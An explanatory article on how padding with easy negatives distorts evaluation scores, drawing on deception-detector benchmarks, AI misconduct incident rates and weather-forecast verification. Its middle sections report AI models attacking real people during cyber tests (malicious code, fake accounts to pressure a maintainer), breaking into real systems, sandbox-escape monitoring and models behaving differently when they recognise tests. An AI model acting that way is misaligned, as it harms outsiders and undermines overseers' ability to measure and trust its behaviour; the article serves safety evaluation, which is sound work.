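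The 1% false-positive rate is a fair guide to how often the probe would flag everyday chats like those used to set the threshold, but not to how often it would flag honest responses in situations where a model might lie. The AUC figures are more useful for that. If the scores for honest and deceptive responses are normally distributed with equal variance, a probe with an AUC of 0.96 that catches 95% of deceptive responses also flags about 20% of honest ones. With an AUC of 0.999 and a hit rate of 99%, it flags about 2%. The researchers concluded that the probes were promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

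*Liars' Bench*, a harder test released later in 2025 by Kretschmar and colleagues, contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four openly available models. Its seven data sets vary the model's reason for lying and the kind of belief it lies about. The three detection methods the researchers tried consistently missed certain kinds of lies, especially when the transcript alone did not show whether the model had lied. Comparing lies with honest responses from the same models removes one source of easy negatives. But many of the reported failures are missed lies, and at a fixed threshold, harder negatives alone would not cause a detector to miss more lies.

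It can also be hard to know which responses are honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model that states something false may be mistaken or playing a role, and a test that counts this as deception rewards a detector for flagging errors or role-play. This problem is more basic than padding, because separating hard negatives from easy ones is only useful if they really are negatives.

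Human labels can help when the deception is visible in the text. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses no activations. It breaks the information given to a model into single facts and weights each one by importance. It then checks whether the model's response omits, distorts, avoids or obscures each fact, and averages the results into a deception score.

The main test contains 600 responses from the model DeepSeek-R1 in situations that put pressure on it to deceive, such as a financial adviser with a reason to misstate a risk. Two experts labelled each response and settled disagreements by discussion. The honest and deceptive cases come from the same situations, so recognizing the situation doesn't help a detector tell them apart. A second test uses 47 longer dialogues from scenarios about fraud, privacy and similar harms. A dialogue counts as deceptive if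 the model tried to deceive, even if it failed, and as honest otherwise.

These are much better negatives than unrelated chat for measuring discrimination, but there are too few to measure a low false positive rate. The prompts also asked DeepSeek-R1 to state its thoughts about the situation with each response. The experts labelled these statements too and found 39.5% deceptive, leaving about 363 honest ones. A detector with no false alarms on these could still have an actual false positive rate of 0.8%, or 8,000 false alarms in a million similar honest cases.

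The high share of deceptive cases also inflates precision, as the high share of attacks does in PIDS-Bench. Estimating how often alarms would be right in everyday use would take a large sample of ordinary conversations as well as the 600 difficult responses.

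## Measured rates of rare dangerous behaviour in AI systems

AI developers also report how often their own systems do something dangerous, such as breaking into a stranger's computer. These figures involve no alarms, so they have no hit rate or precision. Each is the number of incidents divided by the number of runs, where a run is one conversation or one attempt at a task. Runs in which the system had no chance to misbehave pad the total because they count as safe, much as calm mornings counted as correct forecasts for Finley.

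### Runs and opportunities

The rate per run is the share of all runs that contain an incident. The rate per opportunity is the share among only those runs in which misconduct was possible and would have helped the system with its task. If w is the share of runs that offer an opportunity, and incidents happen only in those runs, then

rate per run = w × rate per opportunity.

Suppose an assistant deletes someone else's files in 10% of the runs where that would finish the job sooner, and 2% of its runs are like that. Its rate per run is 0.2%. If requests for recipes then increase the total number of runs tenfold, the rate per run falls to 0.02%, although the assistant is just as careless. The lower figure correctly predicts how many incidents to expect from the new mix of work, but it doesn't measure how often the assistant deletes files when doing so would save time. *Investigating models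 for misalignment*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the task of alignment tests as finding out whether models "actually will misbehave when they have opportunities to do so".

Run length also matters, because a day-long task offers more chances to go wrong than a short chat. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI argues that a test should match both the mix and the length of tasks in real use.

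Many safety tests end with no incidents. If the true incident rate is p, the chance that n independent runs produce no incidents is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the bound is about 3/n. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same arithmetic in reverse. With 100,000 sampled responses, a failure must occur at a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

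Ten thousand runs without an incident therefore give an upper bound of 0.03% per run. If only 200 of them offered an opportunity, the bound per opportunity is 3/200, or 1.5%. The two bounds agree, since 2% of 1.5% is 0.03%, but only the second carries over to a different mix of work. If half the runs of a new product offered the same kind of opportunity, the bound for that product would be 0.75% per run, 25 times the published 0.03%.

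Even the 1.5% upper bound may be too low. Two hundred runs of one scenario are weak evidence about any other scenario, and if repeated runs always turn out the same way, they provide no more evidence than a single run. The bound also assumes that monitors catch every incident. If they catch only a share s of incidents, the bound for n runs rises to 3/(sn), so it doubles to 3% when they miss half.

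OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system with four layers, from probes on a model's activations to automated investigation. OpenAI checks the system against recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which is a way to estimate s, at least for incidents like the recorded ones. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The number of reports is not a rate, and a company that looks harder will probably publish more.

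### The UK test of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could attack computer networks. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, a task known as a capture-the-flag challenge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI reviewed 122 runs of one challenge and found that a model had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of them (8%).

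The rate depends heavily on the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 runs (21%) by its model Claude Mythos 5. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is roughly 10% to 36%, and it applies only to repeated attempts at the same challenge. If those 43 runs are among the 122, the other models together had one such run in 79.

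AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards. Without internet access, no model would have attacked real people in any of the 122 runs, whatever its tendencies.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on to continue, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the summary also included a section with an instruction not to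 attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

In the replays, evidence of harm often failed to stop an attack already under way. The replays can't be used to estimate how often Mythos 5 would start an attack, because every replay began when it was about to do so.

Järviniemi and colleagues studied that question more broadly by using an automated pipeline to write 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each specified a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. Another model, Claude Opus 5, simulated the computers and websites. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not.

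| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

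Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had a rate of zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 never developed an attack on an outsider. GPT-5.5 sometimes did, but mostly stopped because it could not see a way to carry the attack out. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up on an attack because the network blocked email and a captcha kept it from opening an account. Such a run offers no real opportunity to deliver malicious code, even though the test was designed to provide one, so counting it as safe lowers the rate. If practical barriers ended three-quarters of the 40% of runs in which Mythos 5 did not attack, its rate among the remaining runs would be 60 out of 70, or 86%, rather than 60%.

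Järviniemi and colleagues likewise suggest that the models held back by practical barriers could misbehave more often where attacks are easier. They call the stated reasons only indicative, since many transcripts contained a mixture of reasons. Opus 4.8 also often reached its transcript length limit, so longer runs might have raised its 8% rate.

The 0.3% rate for Mythos 5.1 is about one run in 300, and there were only 100 scenarios, so each scenario must have been run several times. If Opus 5.5 also had 300 runs and they were all independent, its rate of zero gives an upper bound of 1%. If runs of the same scenario nearly always end the same way, the bound is closer to 3%, because the 300 runs then give little more information than 100 would.

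### Seven runs in 481 million

In a separate assessment, Anthropic describes four similar incidents from its own tests. Claude models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag challenges built by one outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it open. Three of the incidents were single runs and the fourth consisted of four runs against the same target, for a total of seven runs.

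Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents. It later discovered that this search had missed some transcripts with internet access, which contained the fourth. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

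| Transcripts counted | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| 9.2 million with signs of internet access | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 141,000 in the first scan | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |

A wide search was the right way to look for incidents, and Anthropic did not offer any of these figures as a measure of how safe its models are. Anyone using them that way would have to choose among rates that differ by a factor of nearly 3,000. Even the last rate includes many runs without a faulty connection or a reason to attack anyone outside. When Anthropic simulated elements of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

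The incident rate per run is the product of how often a faulty set-up creates an opportunity and how often a model takes it. Blocking internet access reduces the first factor, and better training reduces the second. A fall in the rate doesn't show which factor changed, so a company might think its models had become safer when it had only blocked their internet access.

Anthropic saw no warning of behaviour this severe in its tests before release. The company says it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Any number of clean results on other exercises would therefore have left the rate of the behaviour in that kind of exercise unknown.

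Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also reports a zero. Automated monitors searched recent internal tests and found no model that had broken out of its sandbox, the walled-off environment meant to contain it, to reach forbidden outside systems. To turn this into a bound on the rate per opportunity, a reader would need the number of runs in which breaking out would have helped the model, as well as the monitors' hit rate. In Anthropic's assessment of its four incidents, one kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. A zero from monitors that miss the most worrying incident is less reassuring than their average hit rate would suggest.

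### Scenarios built to provoke misconduct

Tests made up entirely of tempting situations have the opposite problem, because they produce far higher rates than ordinary use does. Developers often publish both kinds of figure in a system card, the report on testing that accompanies a new model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarizes the card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. Monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's completions. In programming scenarios where the model continued from text the testers supplied, it behaved destructively 18–25% of the time.

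The second figure is at least 1,800 times the first, but this ratio does not measure exaggeration, because the figures cover different kinds of misconduct and a completion may be only one step of a run. Still, it would be badly wrong to use 18% as the risk of an ordinary programming session, or 0.01% as the risk when the model meets an obstacle it could destroy.

Converting a provoked rate into a rate in use requires knowing how often such situations arise, which AISI's 100 scenarios do not measure. The 60% rate for Mythos 5 would mean about 6 attacks per 100,000 runs if one run in 10,000 resembled those scenarios, but 6 per 100 million if one run in ten million did.

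A model's guesses about a test can also change its behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. For example, a model that wrongly thinks a test is about persistence might ignore a warning that it would follow in real use.

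A model that recognizes an alignment test can look safer than it is. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs on AISI's scenarios. Newer Anthropic models did so much more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the fall in attack rate from 60% to 1% or less comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate, by contrast, may be too high as an estimate of what it would do to real people, because in 89% of its runs it reasoned, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise treating attacks made in this belief as important evidence, partly because models sometimes believe they are in a simulation when they are not.

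### Forecasts from smaller samples

The 3/n bound uses only whether each run ended in an incident. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extract more information from each query. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer today might get a dangerous one on the thousandth try. They call the chance of a dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability. If the probabilities for n queries are p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each query once, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is

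1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and larger samples contain more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of these highest probabilities changes in a regular way as the sample grows. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1%. The logarithm has moved a third of the way to zero, from −6.9 to −4.6. If it moves another third of the remaining distance with each tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 5%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%. In practice, the method rescales the ten highest probabilities in the test, fits a line to them, and extends the line to larger samples.

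Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Most of the experiments used the probability that a Claude model would produce one particular harmful answer, or a key word in it, because very small probabilities can be measured this way with little compute. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average and spread of all the queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they encourage a developer to release a model.

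These forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same population as the queries in use. Padding breaks that assumption. If nine harmless queries are added for every relevant one, the ten highest probabilities stay the same, but each represents a tenth of its former share of the sample, so the forecast for 10,000 padded queries is the same as the forecast for 1,000 relevant ones. That forecast would be right for a service with the same mix of users and too low for one that attracts more attackers. The method also doesn't account for attackers who learn from their failures.

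In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues later tested forecasting with ordinary traffic instead of provocative queries. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next response, and counted misbehaviour in 20 categories. After the new model's release, they compared the forecasts with what happened. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

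For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues made the forecasts without looking at the outcomes. They compared the simulation mainly with a set of prompts that OpenAI had selected because earlier models had responded badly to them. Among categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparisons, against 7 of 13 for the selected prompts, which is about what chance would give. Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, because many rates hardly moved. The largest error was for using web search as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a real search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the live service. Williams and colleagues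 suspect the main one was that the simulation generated responses with different software, which they have since fixed.

The model also seldom recognised the simulation as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests.

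Few conversations in ordinary traffic could lead to the worst failures. A catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could include more of the risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling.

Older public data can make the shortage worse. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions were within a factor of about three on average for three recent models, but errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misconduct most closely tied to longer tasks involving tools. About two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting, which gives a model no opportunity to lie about having finished a piece of work.

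Provoked and ordinary tests may still rank models similarly. On 11 models, the ranking from WildChat almost perfectly matched the one from Petri, a tool that builds high-stakes scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may reflect general safety. More cautiously, they also suggest that common failures such as overconfidence may dominate both rankings, in which case the match would offer little reassurance about rare, serious failures.

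### Capability scores and the first crossing

Padding can also make a system look less capable of something dangerous. Suppose a model is tested on 100 hacking tasks. Twenty resemble the attack that worries the test's designers, 50 need unrelated skills that the model lacks, and 30 are impossible because of faults in the set-up. If the model solves 16 of the first 20 and nothing else, its success rate is 80% on the relevant tasks but 16% overall. If the designers require stronger safeguards once the overall rate reaches 50%, the model could solve every relevant task without triggering them, because it would still score only 20%.

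Removing the impossible tasks would correct part of the error, but they may be worth keeping to test for misconduct. A task with no permitted solution can lead a model to look for a forbidden one, and Anthropic has added such a task to its pre-release tests. A task that pads a capability score can therefore provide a real opportunity in a misconduct test.

Some developers set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards, and judge each new model against them. If a company has correctly judged 30 models to be below a threshold, its accuracy is 100%, but it would have scored the same by writing "below" without testing anything. The record is some evidence about false alarms, since none in 30 gives an upper bound of about 10% on the false-alarm rate, although most of the early models were probably so weak that the verdict was obvious. It contains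 no evidence about missed crossings, because no model was above the threshold and the hit rate is therefore undefined.

Correct verdicts on weak models don't show whether a test will catch the first model to cross a capability threshold, just as quiet days don't show whether a solar forecaster will catch the first strong flare after a calm period. Even if a test catches the only crossing so far, the 95% lower bound on its hit rate is only 5%. Catching three out of three would raise the bound to 37%, but a developer crosses a given threshold for the first time only once. Evaluators could learn more by giving the test to systems that already have the capability, such as a model trained for it or a team of human experts. If the test puts them below the threshold, it would probably miss a new model too.

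A developer can also act before it knows whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. thezvi's *Claude 4 You* quotes Anthropic's announcement that it was launching Claude Opus 4 with its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, partly to limit help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic did this as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold. Safety then depended less on the test detecting the first model to cross it. The decision also produced a borderline case with no confirmed answer, which anyone who later scores the company's verdicts only on confirmed cases would have to leave out.

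## When leaving out quiet cases is fair

Leaving out the easy negatives is the obvious way to correct for padding. If the test drops the off-season days, the hazard detector's Peirce score falls from 0.77 back to 0.50, which is a better guide to its skill in season. But a tester could also drop cases that the detector got wrong, so it matters how the tester decides which cases to leave out.

### Sorting by season or by outcome

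Meteorologists have long scored forecasts in separate groups. In *Survey of Common Verification Methods in Meteorology*, Stanski, Wilson and Burrows (1989) call this external stratification when the groups don't depend on the weather element being forecast. Grouping by season or time of day is common. In Canada, precipitation forecasts are usually more accurate in winter than in summer, when showers are small and hard to predict. Internal stratification groups cases by the weather element itself, either as forecast or as observed.

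A tester can keep only the storm season, places with a strong radar echo or requests about chemistry without knowing how any case ended. Keeping only the weeks in which an event happened requires knowing the outcomes. Both methods remove quiet cases, but the second also removes the threatening weeks in which nothing happened, which a seasonal window would keep. Those weeks contain many of the hard negatives.

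In 1995, Murphy set out a method for external stratification. The tester chooses a variable that describes the conditions of interest "completely and unambiguously" and makes a separate table for each of its values. Anyone comparing several forecasting systems should use the same groups for all of them. Glahn relied on this condition when he objected that Brooks's difficult tornado situations might not be the same kind every year.

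Testers can sort cases by outcome and still assess a detector fairly if they report both the hit rate, which uses only events, and the false positive rate, which uses only non-events. The assessment is no longer fair if they discard the non-events.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose a forecaster believes a storm has a 10% chance of striking, and testers score the probability she announces, p, by its squared error. If they score every such day, her expected penalty is 0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9p², which is lowest at p = 0.1. If they score only the days when a storm struck, the second term disappears and the penalty is lowest at p = 1, so she does best by announcing a 100% chance of a storm every day.

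*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem. They see it in the attention that newspapers paid to economists who had predicted the 2007–08 financial crisis. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) points out that a prediction of a crisis goes unnoticed while the economy does well, but brings interviews and book sales if the crisis comes.

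Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part, which accounted for a third of the variance, and a random part. A perfect forecaster predicted the predictable part, and another forecaster always predicted the long-term average. An "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 standard deviations to every prediction. Lower scores are better in every column.

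| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, highest 5% of outcomes | Weighted score, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.018 |
| Long-term average | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 0.575 |

The extremist does best on the highest outcomes because much of the value of most of them comes from the random part. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster predicted 0.67 on average, which is 1.33 too low, and the extremist predicted 3.17, which is only 1.17 too high. The effect disappears if events are predictable enough. When Lerch and colleagues made the random part small, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the extremes.

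Tichy explains the same bias with a supermarket example. Every item that sold nothing on a given day looks over-forecast, because sales forecasts can't be negative. He recommends grouping items by predicted rather than actual sales, then checking whether average actual sales match the prediction. In *Sample Stratification in Verification of Ensemble Forecasts of Continuous Scalar Variables* (2017), Bellier, Zin and Bontron likewise show that grouping by outcome makes calibrated rainfall forecasts look faulty. They warn that grouping by forecast can also produce statistical artefacts, but offer a graphical test for detecting them.

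The dilemma also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. Over all 106 quarters, a model whose parameters changed over time predicted growth better than a simpler model with fixed ones. On the roughly 10% of quarters with growth below 0.1%, the simpler model did better, though that is too few quarters to show which model is better. On the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed better at predicting inflation four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which is hard to believe of any forecast.

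If a test of a yes-or-no detector includes only events, it can't record false alarms or correct negatives, so a detector that always gives an alarm gets a perfect score. Testing only around the times when events occurred has a similar but less obvious effect. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a set of tests for weather models, calculates the false alarm ratio only on severe weather days, within a region drawn partly from storm reports. If a model predicts severe storms on a threatening day when none form, the ratio apparently leaves out that error. *Extreme Weather Bench* says that current AI forecasts are too coarse to fill in the whole two-by-two table, so the options were limited, but the ratio is still a poor guide to how often a model gives false alarms in general.

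### Scores weighted towards extremes

Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring every case with a rule that gives more weight to the extreme part of the scale. The rule should be proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. For a quantity such as temperature, one such rule is the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score:

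weighted score = ∫ w(z) [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz.

Here y is the temperature that occurred, and F(z) is the forecast probability that it would be no higher than z. The term 1(y ≤ z) equals 1 if the temperature was no higher than z and 0 otherwise. For each z, the squared bracket is therefore the Brier score for forecasting whether the temperature will stay at or below z. The integral adds up these scores, each weighted by w(z). To concentrate on heat above 40 °C, a tester can set w to 1 above 40 and to 0 below.

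The weight depends on the question, z, not on the outcome, y. If testers multiplied an ordinary score by a weight that depended on y, the dilemma would return, because a forecaster who is scored only when the temperature passes 40 °C does best by giving no probability to lower temperatures.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the score with a forecast centred on 41 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C, at a place where the record is 40 °C. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the penalty is about 1.45. If it stays anywhere below the record, the penalty is 0.60, because the forecast gave an 84% chance of breaking the record. A forecaster who exaggerated by moving the centre to 43 °C would cut the penalty to 0.23 if the temperature reached 43 °C, but raise it to 2.44 if the temperature stayed below the record.

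In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the weighted score again ranks the extremist last, but it barely separates the perfect forecaster (0.018) from one who only knows the long-term average (0.019).

The choice of cases also affects a current dispute over AI weather models. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that these models did worse than a leading physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Their evidence included errors measured when records were broken. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models on all cases in 2020, using weighted scores. The AI model GraphCast beat the physics-based model on monthly records for every variable and lead time tested.

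Biegert and colleagues first turned each model's single-value forecasts into probabilities, using a method that corrects systematic errors with the test data. Their result therefore measures the information in the forecasts rather than the accuracy of the raw temperatures. Someone who read the temperatures directly off an AI model's map could still be surprised by a record temperature.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) say their comparison avoids the dilemma because they fixed their thresholds in advance from past climate. That can't be the whole reason, because Zhang and colleagues also defined records from earlier years. The more important difference is that Wessel and colleagues' main scores include cases when no record was broken.

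Scoring every case doesn't inflate the skill score in these comparisons, at least when the reference is another good forecast. On a mild day, both models give almost no probability to a record, so both penalties are close to zero. Adding a thousand such days barely changes the ratio of their total penalties.

But a model can score well overall and still forecast the events themselves poorly. Van Velthoven and colleagues split each weighted score into a part from cases with a record and a part from cases without one. For heat records two days ahead, the AI model WeatherNext 2 scored 21% better than the physics-based ensemble, and about 99% of the improvement came from cases without a record. In cases with a record, its error over the whole range of temperatures was 3% larger than the ensemble's. But for the most extreme cold, its weighted penalty on the events themselves was about half the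 ensemble's. Giving little probability to records that don't happen is a real skill, but a city preparing for heatwaves would want to see both parts of the score.

Weighted scores also need a test that contains events. If nothing in the test passes the threshold, the penalty depends only on the probability each forecaster gave to the extremes, and the forecaster who gave them the least probability gets the best score. Lerch and colleagues found that this can favour the wrong forecast when the true distribution has more extremes than the forecasts allow for. They also found that weighted scores were often no better than ordinary ones at detecting which of two forecasts is superior.

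### Two detectors that match in season

A window chosen by season avoids the forecaster's dilemma, but it can still mislead because it leaves out false alarms in the off season. Suppose detector A is the seasonal hazard detector from the worked example, which gives no alarms in the off season. Detector B gives the same alarms in season but adds 900 false alarms over the 9,000 off-season days.

| | Season, A or B | Whole year, A | Whole year, B |
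|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Misses | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| False alarms | 270 | 270 | 1,170 |
| Correct negatives | 630 | 9,630 | 8,730 |
| Peirce | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Heidke | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 23% | 23% | 6% |

These detectors score the same on a seasonal test. If users switch the detector off when the season ends, the seasonal test is the right one. If they leave it running, B gives more than three times as many alarms as A and detects no more events.

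The whole-year Peirce score ranks A above B, but B's score also rises, from 0.50 for the season to 0.68 for the year. B's false positive rate is 30% in season and 10% in the off season, so adding the off-season days lowers its overall rate even though they bring 900 more false alarms. Someone who saw only those two scores might think that running B all year was an improvement.

### What else a restricted test can hide

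Events can also happen outside the window. If ten more events struck in the off season and A missed them all, its hit rate would fall from 80% to 73%, but a seasonal test would still give 80%. This is a risk with tornadoes. *Historical Records and Patterns*, from the National Centers for Environmental Information, explains that the US has no national tornado season because a tornado can strike somewhere in the country at any time of year.

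The events outside a window may be the ones that forecasters miss most often. Brotzge and Erickson (2010), in *Tornadoes without NWS warning*, found that just over 26% of reported US tornadoes from 2000 to 2004 had no warning. The hardest tornadoes to warn of were the first of the day and those that were the only one that day in a local office's area. More than half of those single tornadoes had no warning. A test restricted to active days would leave out many of these, just as one restricted to active periods on the Sun would leave out the first strong flare after a calm month.

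The season for a rare event can also shift. *Behind the Paper*, a post about a study of 63 years of tornado records, reports that the most likely time for a US tornado day has moved about three weeks earlier, from mid-June to late May. Outbreaks have become more common in the cool months. A window that once held nearly all the events may therefore need checking every few years.

Testing a detector only in dangerous periods can also raise its precision without any gain in skill, as with the flare alarms issued just after an X-class flare. The higher precision is correct for someone who uses the detector only in those periods, but too high for anyone else.

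Finally, users have to be able to tell when the window applies. A calendar is enough for a season, but a misuse classifier tested only on chemistry requests needs a filter to pick those requests out of ordinary traffic. Murphy described how a forecaster can multiply the probability of a weather condition by the probability of the event given that condition. A restricted test measures performance only when the condition is already known to hold. If the filter recognizes 90% of the dangerous chemistry requests and the classifier catches 80% of those it receives, the system catches 72% of the dangerous requests. The filter will also pass on some requests unrelated to chemistry, and the restricted test doesn't show how the classifier handles them.

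Sometimes the condition is known too late to be useful. For example, emergency staff need a sepsis score before they know which patients the hospital will admit.

### How to check a test window

Leaving out cases without events or alarms removes only correct negatives. But the restricted test does not count any events or alarms in the cases it omits. This suggests four requirements for a fair window.

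1. Fix the window before seeing the results, using something that users will know when the detector has to act. It must not depend on the detector's output, and it must be the same for every detector in the comparison.
2. Count every event and every alarm that the window leaves out.
3. Report the counts for each group and for the whole.
4. Reweight the groups to match the mix of cases expected in use.

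The storm mask for tornado warnings fails the first requirement because it drops areas under a clear sky only if no warning covers them. Where nobody records the non-events, the tester must also decide in advance what counts as a case. In *Challenges of incorporating the event-based perspective into verification techniques*, Wandishin, Layne and colleagues (2014) raise this problem for storms near airports and turbulence along flight paths.

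The second requirement is usually easy to meet, because events and alarms are both rare and someone has normally recorded them. In the example, meeting it would reveal B's 900 alarms. A count of zero events is less conclusive. By the 3/n rule, 9,000 independent days without an event are compatible with a true rate of one event in 3,000 days, or an average of three events in another off season of the same length. Three more events would hardly matter beside the 100 in season, but they would matter if the season had only five.

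Reporting each group separately also avoids arguments about which single number is right. B has no off-season hit rate, and so no Peirce score, because no events occurred then. Its off-season result is 900 false alarms in 9,000 days. Users can combine that with the seasonal result in the proportion that fits their own use. B's precision is 23% for someone who runs it only in season, 18% for someone who adds an equal number of off-season days, and 6% over the full year.

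The safest way to reweight is to scale the counts and then calculate the score, because averaging the groups' scores can give a badly wrong answer. Richling, Grieger and Rust (2023), in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*, give the exact relation for skill scores that compare a forecast's average error with that of a reference forecast:

overall skill = sum over groups of (share of cases) × (skill in the group) × (reference error in the group / reference error overall).

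In an example invented by Richling and colleagues, two groups of equal size have skill scores of 0.15 and 0.08. The average is 0.115, but the overall skill is 0.09 because the reference forecast's error is about ten times as large in the group with the lower skill, which gives that group about ten times the influence. Halving the forecast's error in the other group raises its skill from 0.15 to 0.58, but the overall skill only to 0.13. Richling and colleagues connect this with Simpson's paradox, in which a pooled result differs misleadingly from the results in its parts. The rainfall scores had a related problem, which Hamill and Juras reduced by averaging skill within groups.

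Reweighting can correct for having too many or too few cases of a known kind, but not for a kind the test never included or a group whose members are harder in real use than in the test. For example, a classifier's false positive rate on chemistry exam questions may not apply to the questions that working chemists ask.

### Choosing the groups after seeing the results

One objection is that analysts can choose groups that give the result they want. A developer could define the season to begin a week after the detector's worst failure, or call a set of requests "out of scope" because the classifier handled them badly. Even for an honest analyst, trying many windows makes a lucky result more likely. Suppose two detectors are equally good and their developer compares them in 20 independent windows at the usual 5% significance level. The chance that the developer's favourite will be significantly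 ahead in at least one window is about 40%.

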